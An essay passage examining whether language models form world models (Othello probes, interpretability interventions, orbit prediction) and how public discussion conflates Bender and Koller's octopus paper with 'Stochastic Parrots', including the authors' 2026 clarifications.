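"Stochastic Parrots" denied that generated text rests on "any model of the world", because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". That reason is relevant to whether a network has communicative intent or a model of its reader, but it doesn't show that a network couldn't form a model of what a text describes, which would help it predict the text. Bender and Koller had been more careful. They accepted that a network's internal representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but objected that these representations lack an interpretation.

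The best-known early test of the denial used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small network on 20 million randomly played games, written as lists of moves. The network was never shown a board or told the rules, yet only 0.01% of the moves it predicted were illegal. Probes could recover the contents of the squares from the network's internal numbers with an error of 1.7%. When the researchers changed those numbers to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Even when they removed an opening from the training games, the network still predicted legal moves after it, so it had not simply memorised the games.

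Later work extended this finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the exercise with seven language models and found that all of them recovered the layout of the board. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied the internal workings of one of the company's chatbots. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one for California, the answer became Sacramento. *Understanding Large Language Models* also reports that intermediate symbolic representations have emerged in networks that were not built to store symbols.

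There is also good evidence on the other side. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of orbiting planets, and it predicted the paths well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law those answers implied changed from one sample of data to another. Networks trained on Othello had a related weakness. On new tasks, they tended to treat different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves.

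Taken literally, the claim that language models lack "any" model of the world has not held up. The Othello network was trained only to predict sequences, yet it has internal states that track the board and affect its moves. But Othello is a very favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the position, while ordinary text never completely determines the state of the world. Vafa's results also show that a network can predict very well without a single coherent model. We don't yet know how much of the world large language models represent, or whether those representations fit together. Further progress will come from altering internal states, as in the Dallas example, and from checking whether a network uses the same representation for tasks it was not trained on.

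In 2026 Bender said that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis, and that the argument is in the 2020 paper. Some of the 2021 wording fits this. Bender and colleagues refer readers to the earlier paper for the claim that training on form gives no access to meaning. Later they discuss harms from "LMs used as stochastic parrots" and ask how to prevent them while still using the same models for speech recognition. There the phrase seems to name a way of using a model, regardless of how the model works internally.

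The sentence that introduces the phrase is harder to read that way. It begins "Contrary to how it may seem when we observe its output" and describes how a language model produces text. Evidence about the inside of the network bears on whether that description is correct. Bender and colleagues urged researchers to focus on "understanding how machines are achieving the tasks in question", as the Othello and Dallas experiments do.

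If the whole argument is in the 2020 paper, as Bender reads it, then that argument supports the phrase "stochastic parrots" only for systems that learn from text alone. Applying the phrase to a model with post-training and images takes a further argument, which her own concession about images makes harder to give.

### Koller's later views

Koller has continued to argue that training of this kind has limits in principle, while basing much of his research on large language models. Hershcovich and Donatelli (2021) interviewed him for *Climbing the Hill of Computational Semantics* in the spring after "Stochastic Parrots" came out. According to Søgaard, Koller qualified the claim in that interview that a language model would eventually fail a Turing test.

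Koller's most recent statement is the abstract of *LLMs for language and reasoning* (Koller, 2026), a lecture that the University of Potsdam's *KI und Sprache* (2026) lists for 24 June. In it he promises arguments that the way large language models are trained "cannot, in principle, lead to human-level language understanding". The wording resembles that of the 2020 paper, but the claim covers more systems, since his example is ChatGPT, which has post-training. It also denies them less, because a system could fall well short of human-level understanding and still have learned a good deal of meaning. He adds that these models "seem to encode unprecedented amounts of knowledge about the world", though he calls that knowledge faulty and inconsistent.

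His keynote abstract for LUHME is less settled. He has no doubt that large language models are revolutionising his field, but he describes himself as "personally torn" about whether this is a good thing and whether anyone can overcome the models' inability to tell truth reliably from falsehood.

Much of Koller's research concerns sentences whose structure a model has not met in training. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, found that neural networks that turn one sequence into another did badly on these sentences, and that systems with built-in linguistic knowledge often did better. A 2023 test he helped design has 17 kinds of unfamiliar structure. Networks of the type behind today's language models got at most 40.6% right, while a parser with built-in grammatical structure got 70.8%. In another 2023 study he co-wrote, GPT-4 tried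 to separate the meanings of ambiguous sentences. Crowd workers judged only 32% of its answers correct, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. These scores are for models that developers have long since replaced.

Other results are more favourable to the networks. In 2024 Lindemann, Koller and Titov trained a network to imitate simple machines that rewrite strings step by step, and then found signs that it kept track of the internal states of machines it had not seen before. Because they had trained it to simulate such machines, this is weaker evidence than Othello about what text prediction alone produces. A year later Koller and two colleagues combined a language model with symbolic memory and problem-solving, and their best agent found optimal solutions to 45% of the games in a two-player route-planning task. Koller is also the spokesperson for a research group on "neuroexplicit" models,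 a name that reflects the same interest in combining neural networks with explicit structure.

Koller has no known published view on "Stochastic Parrots". The reference list of the 2021 interview omits it, but the list contains only three papers, all his own, so the omission doesn't show what he thinks of it.

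## How public discussion merges the two

People regularly treat the octopus paper and "Stochastic Parrots" as if they made a single argument. Usually they merge the two papers' claims about understanding, which do overlap. Often they also reduce "Stochastic Parrots" to that one point and leave out its sections on energy, training data and accountability.

### One argument, two animals

On 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." The tweet turns the phrase into a theory of how people and machines produce language, and leaves out everything else in the 2021 paper. Bender's response, which Weil reports, was on the same subject. She said that people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they will devalue themselves to match. The usual short definition of the phrase is just as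 narrow. It fairly summarizes one sentence in the paper, treating the phrase as a metaphor for language models as systems that statistically mimic text without really understanding it.

Weil's profile of Bender, published in New York magazine on 1 March 2023, covers the harms, including biased training data and damage to the climate. But it merges two episodes of the octopus story. In Weil's version, the octopus fails because it can't tell A to build a catapult to fight off the bear. This leaves out the earlier episode, in which the octopus gets away with a stock compliment about the catapult because A supplies the meaning. That episode is the part of the story closest to the 2021 paper's account of readers.

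Later in the profile, Weil writes that if Manning is right about meaning, "LLMs are not the octopus", and in the next sentence she adds that stochastic parrots are not "just dumbly coughing up words". Manning's view would undermine both papers' claims about meaning, but it has no bearing on the concerns in "Stochastic Parrots" about carbon emissions and undocumented data.

A week before the profile appeared, two researchers in Sweden held a seminar on the papers. The University of Gothenburg's announcement, *Climbing from a parrot to an octopus* (2023), introduces the papers separately, but then says the octopus paper's main argument is that language models will fail as conversation partners "while incurring the costs pointed out in the parrots paper". Bender and Koller's argument was not about those costs, and "Stochastic Parrots" came out eight months after their paper.

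Scholars more often merge the papers by citing them side by side. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) cite both, along with a work by Gary Marcus, for the view that language models are "inherently incapable of understanding because they observe form without meaning". This fits the 2020 paper, within the limits it set, and one part of the 2021 paper's argument. But Goldstein and Stanovsky also think the debate stems from a disagreement about consciousness, and they quote "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence. The quoted passage describes people who know what they have in common and form a picture of each other's states of mind. It doesn't mention subjective experience, so the merged argument now includes a claim about consciousness that neither paper makes.

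Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, attributes one core intuition to "the parrot and octopus claims", that a system without causal contact with the world cannot refer to anything in it. He introduces the octopus argument as in line with the stochastic parrot objection, which makes the earlier paper sound like support for the later one. Lyre argues that language models develop models of the world and so have an elementary understanding of language. If he is right, the 2021 paper's phrase "without any reference to meaning" is wrong, but most of the paper is unaffected.

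In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the blogger SE Gyges accepts the ethical concerns in "Stochastic Parrots" and suggests that it should have been at least two papers. But Gyges argues against the parrot metaphor partly by arguing against Bender and Koller's octopus argument. Bender and Koller had written that a network's internal representations are not enough to build a coconut catapult correctly. Gyges answers that some models trained only on text can explain how to build one, and points to an early version of GPT-4 that worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. This is a good answer to the remark about catapults, but it doesn't settle whether the model connects the word "egg" with eggs, because Bender and Koller would say that the reader makes that connection.

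By 2025 "parrots" had become a name for one side of the debate over whether chatbots really understand. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes a debate on that question between Bender and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who led a 2023 paper reporting "sparks" of general intelligence in language models.

### Why the papers run together

Bender is the first author of both papers, so a profile or interview about her naturally moves from one to the other. The 2021 paper also relies on the 2020 paper for its claim about meaning. Gyges describes the earlier framework as "inherited, not re-argued", and anyone who wants to examine the argument has to go back to the 2020 paper.

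Bender's talks link the papers even more closely, because the audience hears about one right after the other from the same speaker. In her slides for *ChatGP-why*, a talk on 18 September 2023, she tells the octopus story in a part headed "Form vs. meaning" and covers the dangers of stochastic parrots in the next part. A later talk on medical uses of language models follows the same order.

In the 2023 slides, Bender also updates the octopus argument with a new thought experiment. Someone who knows no Thai sits in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food but nobody to talk to, and the librarians have removed every document that contains pictures or a language other than Thai. Bender argues that this person could learn Thai only by bringing in outside information, such as by finding a translation of a book they already know. She is repeating the 2020 argument, just before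 she introduces the parrots.

She also said in 2026 that the octopus and the parrot were both attempts to show people outside the field vividly what these systems do. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* quotes her as saying that the phrase "stochastic parrots" conveys "the notion that these systems are not understanding". People who take the phrase to be about understanding are therefore reading it as one of its authors does.

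The phrase is also much better known than the paper. It is short, funny and in the title, and the American Dialect Society nominated it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023. The paper's abstract is about costs, data and planning, and does not mention meaning or understanding. Someone who knows only the phrase could reasonably read the abstract and think it belonged to a different paper.

### The authors' corrections

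Two of the 2021 paper's authors tried to correct popular usage in the spring of 2026. In March, Mitchell denied in the title of a post that "AI" is a stochastic parrot. She argues that the phrase describes language models, whereas an AI system may contain a language model among other components. She adds that parroting doesn't mean repeating text word for word, and presents the phrase as a way to avoid mistaking fluent output for intelligence.

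Distinguishing the model from the system makes the claim narrower and easier to defend. It also makes the phrase "stochastic parrot" less useful to the public, who mostly use language models as parts of products such as ChatGPT.

Bender's post followed in May. She, too, rejects the wording "AI is a stochastic parrot", and her 2023 slides had already described text generators as "Not 'AI'". She objects to "just a stochastic parrot" because she did not intend the phrase to belittle the technology. She responds to the claim that researchers have disproved it by saying that the phrase is a description, not a hypothesis.

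Her objection to "just" would be stronger if she had always been as careful herself. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in which she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared using one to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, the comparison is wrong, because a Magic 8 Ball does not get better at arithmetic with training, though she may have meant that nothing in the process aims at truth. The comparison also belittles the technology more than either paper did.

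### Seven claims, or eight

Critics argue that the public is not to blame for the confusion, because the 2021 paper never made clear what "stochastic parrot" means. People have used the phrase to make at least seven different claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| What a speaker may mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model only stores which words tend to follow which | Internal states that do more than this, as in the Othello network |
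| It lacks the operations that make up reasoning, such as weighing alternatives | Good results, but only if results are what define reasoning |
| Its reasoning is a surface pattern that will break on unfamiliar problems | Reliable work on unfamiliar problems |
| It cannot revise its beliefs, because its parameters are fixed after training | Learning from the prompt, unless only changed parameters count |
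| It cannot answer for what it says, so it takes no real part in giving reasons | A social decision to hold it answerable |
| It has no goals of its own | Lasting goal-directed behaviour, unless such goals don't count |
| It lacks consciousness or a soul | Nothing that a model could do |

According to these critics, the vagueness lets people who disagree sound like allies. Someone who thinks the models are trivial and someone who wants companies held responsible for them can both say "stochastic parrots", though they would recommend different policies. A speaker who loses the argument over one claim can also switch to another without admitting it.

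This is a fair complaint about how people use the phrase. Its first claim is less fair to the 2021 paper, which describes big steps from simple word-counting models to the networks of its day, although "haphazardly stitching together" does invite that reading. Even sympathetic readers are unsure what "stochastic parrot" covers. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer who went through the relevant passage line by line, takes it to mean systems that produce fluent text "with no informed intention and operate without accountability", but he admits that the authors may have meant something else.

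One reader objected that the list of seven omits grounding, the link between words and things that the octopus lacks in the catapult and bear episodes. Grounding is the main point of the 2020 paper, but people who start from the phrase "stochastic parrots" can easily overlook it. The same reader noted that some of these claims can be read in two ways. "Only people who share a social world can understand language" could be a prediction, in which case a capable model would be evidence against it, or a definition, which no model's capabilities could refute. Bender and Koller's thesis has the same ambiguity.

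### The case for reading them together

Treating the two papers as one argument is sometimes reasonable. In her 2023 slides, Bender attributes the harms of generated text largely to fluent output combined with the "human tendency to attribute meaning to text". The octopus story shows how this happens to one reader, and "Stochastic Parrots" describes the consequences when the reader is a police officer with a mistranslated post or a newcomer to an extremist message board. Reading the papers together helps because "Stochastic Parrots" explains the process only briefly and the octopus paper doesn't show why it matters outside research.

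It is also reasonable to test the phrase against the 2020 paper, because Bender says the argument for it is there. Gyges is therefore right to examine how Bender and Koller defined meaning. But this reason applies only to the sentence about meaning and to the harms that come from readers' trust.

### What the merging costs

When people treat the papers as one, evidence against one claim seems to refute every claim in both. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of invented languages with rare or unheard-of features to four language models, one of them in two modes. The models saw no sample sentences, and familiar word patterns often favored a wrong answer. Even so, the models' outputs generally shifted in the direction the rules required, and some matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that these results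 refute a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", the view that surface statistics explain everything a model does.

The experiment is good evidence against that hypothesis. The authors say they are testing what people often take the phrase to imply, whatever its original intent, but the title doesn't mention this. The results do little to weaken the 2020 thesis, because most of the models had training beyond text prediction, and because a model could follow many such rules by using relations among words, which Bender and Koller agree can be learned from text. The results are irrelevant to the 2021 paper's case about costs.

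Critics can keep these claims apart. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) accepts the 2021 paper's argument about bias and disputes only the idea that models merely produce the next most likely token. Its evidence includes models' ability to interpret new uses of an invented idiom, "winking at pringles" (indulging in frivolity), after a single example.

Merging the papers also hides the difference between a prediction and a warning. When people ask how she feels now that her predictions have come true, Bender answers in her slides, "Those weren't predictions, they were warnings!" The 2020 paper did make a prediction, about sums, and it failed. Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell had no part in that paper, but anyone who treats the two as one is likely to count the failure against their warnings in "Stochastic Parrots".

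When public discussion merges the two papers, the more serious loss is that people overlook the harms "Stochastic Parrots" describes. In *On Flocks*, Salvaggio recalls defending the phrase to a room of people who design AI agents and realising that "once people hear 'stochastic parrots' they often just stop listening". He also quotes a widely read article from late 2025 in which Dan Kagan-Kans blames the phrase for persuading much of the intellectual left that questions about AI's abilities are settled. Salvaggio answers that the serious criticism never depended on AI systems being useless.

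Gyges, who thinks the claim about meaning is false, agrees with him on this. If language models couldn't write passable essays, students handing in generated ones would not be a problem, and governments would have no reason to use the models for surveillance. Bender makes a similar point about search in her 2023 slides, where she calls a language model "arguably more dangerous at 95% accurate than 70%". A debate about whether the models work well therefore leaves out the harm they do because they work well.

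When people merge the two papers, they associate Koller with claims from "Stochastic Parrots", which he did not write. He did help to shape the octopus. Bender recalled in 2026 that she first told the story about a dolphin, and that Koller preferred an octopus because its surroundings are less like ours. But Lyre criticises the sceptics as a group for their "simplistic and premature analogies of octopuses and parrots", and the Gothenburg announcement attaches environmental costs to Koller's argument about meaning. In one online discussion, a link labelled "octopus paper" led to "Stochastic Parrots".
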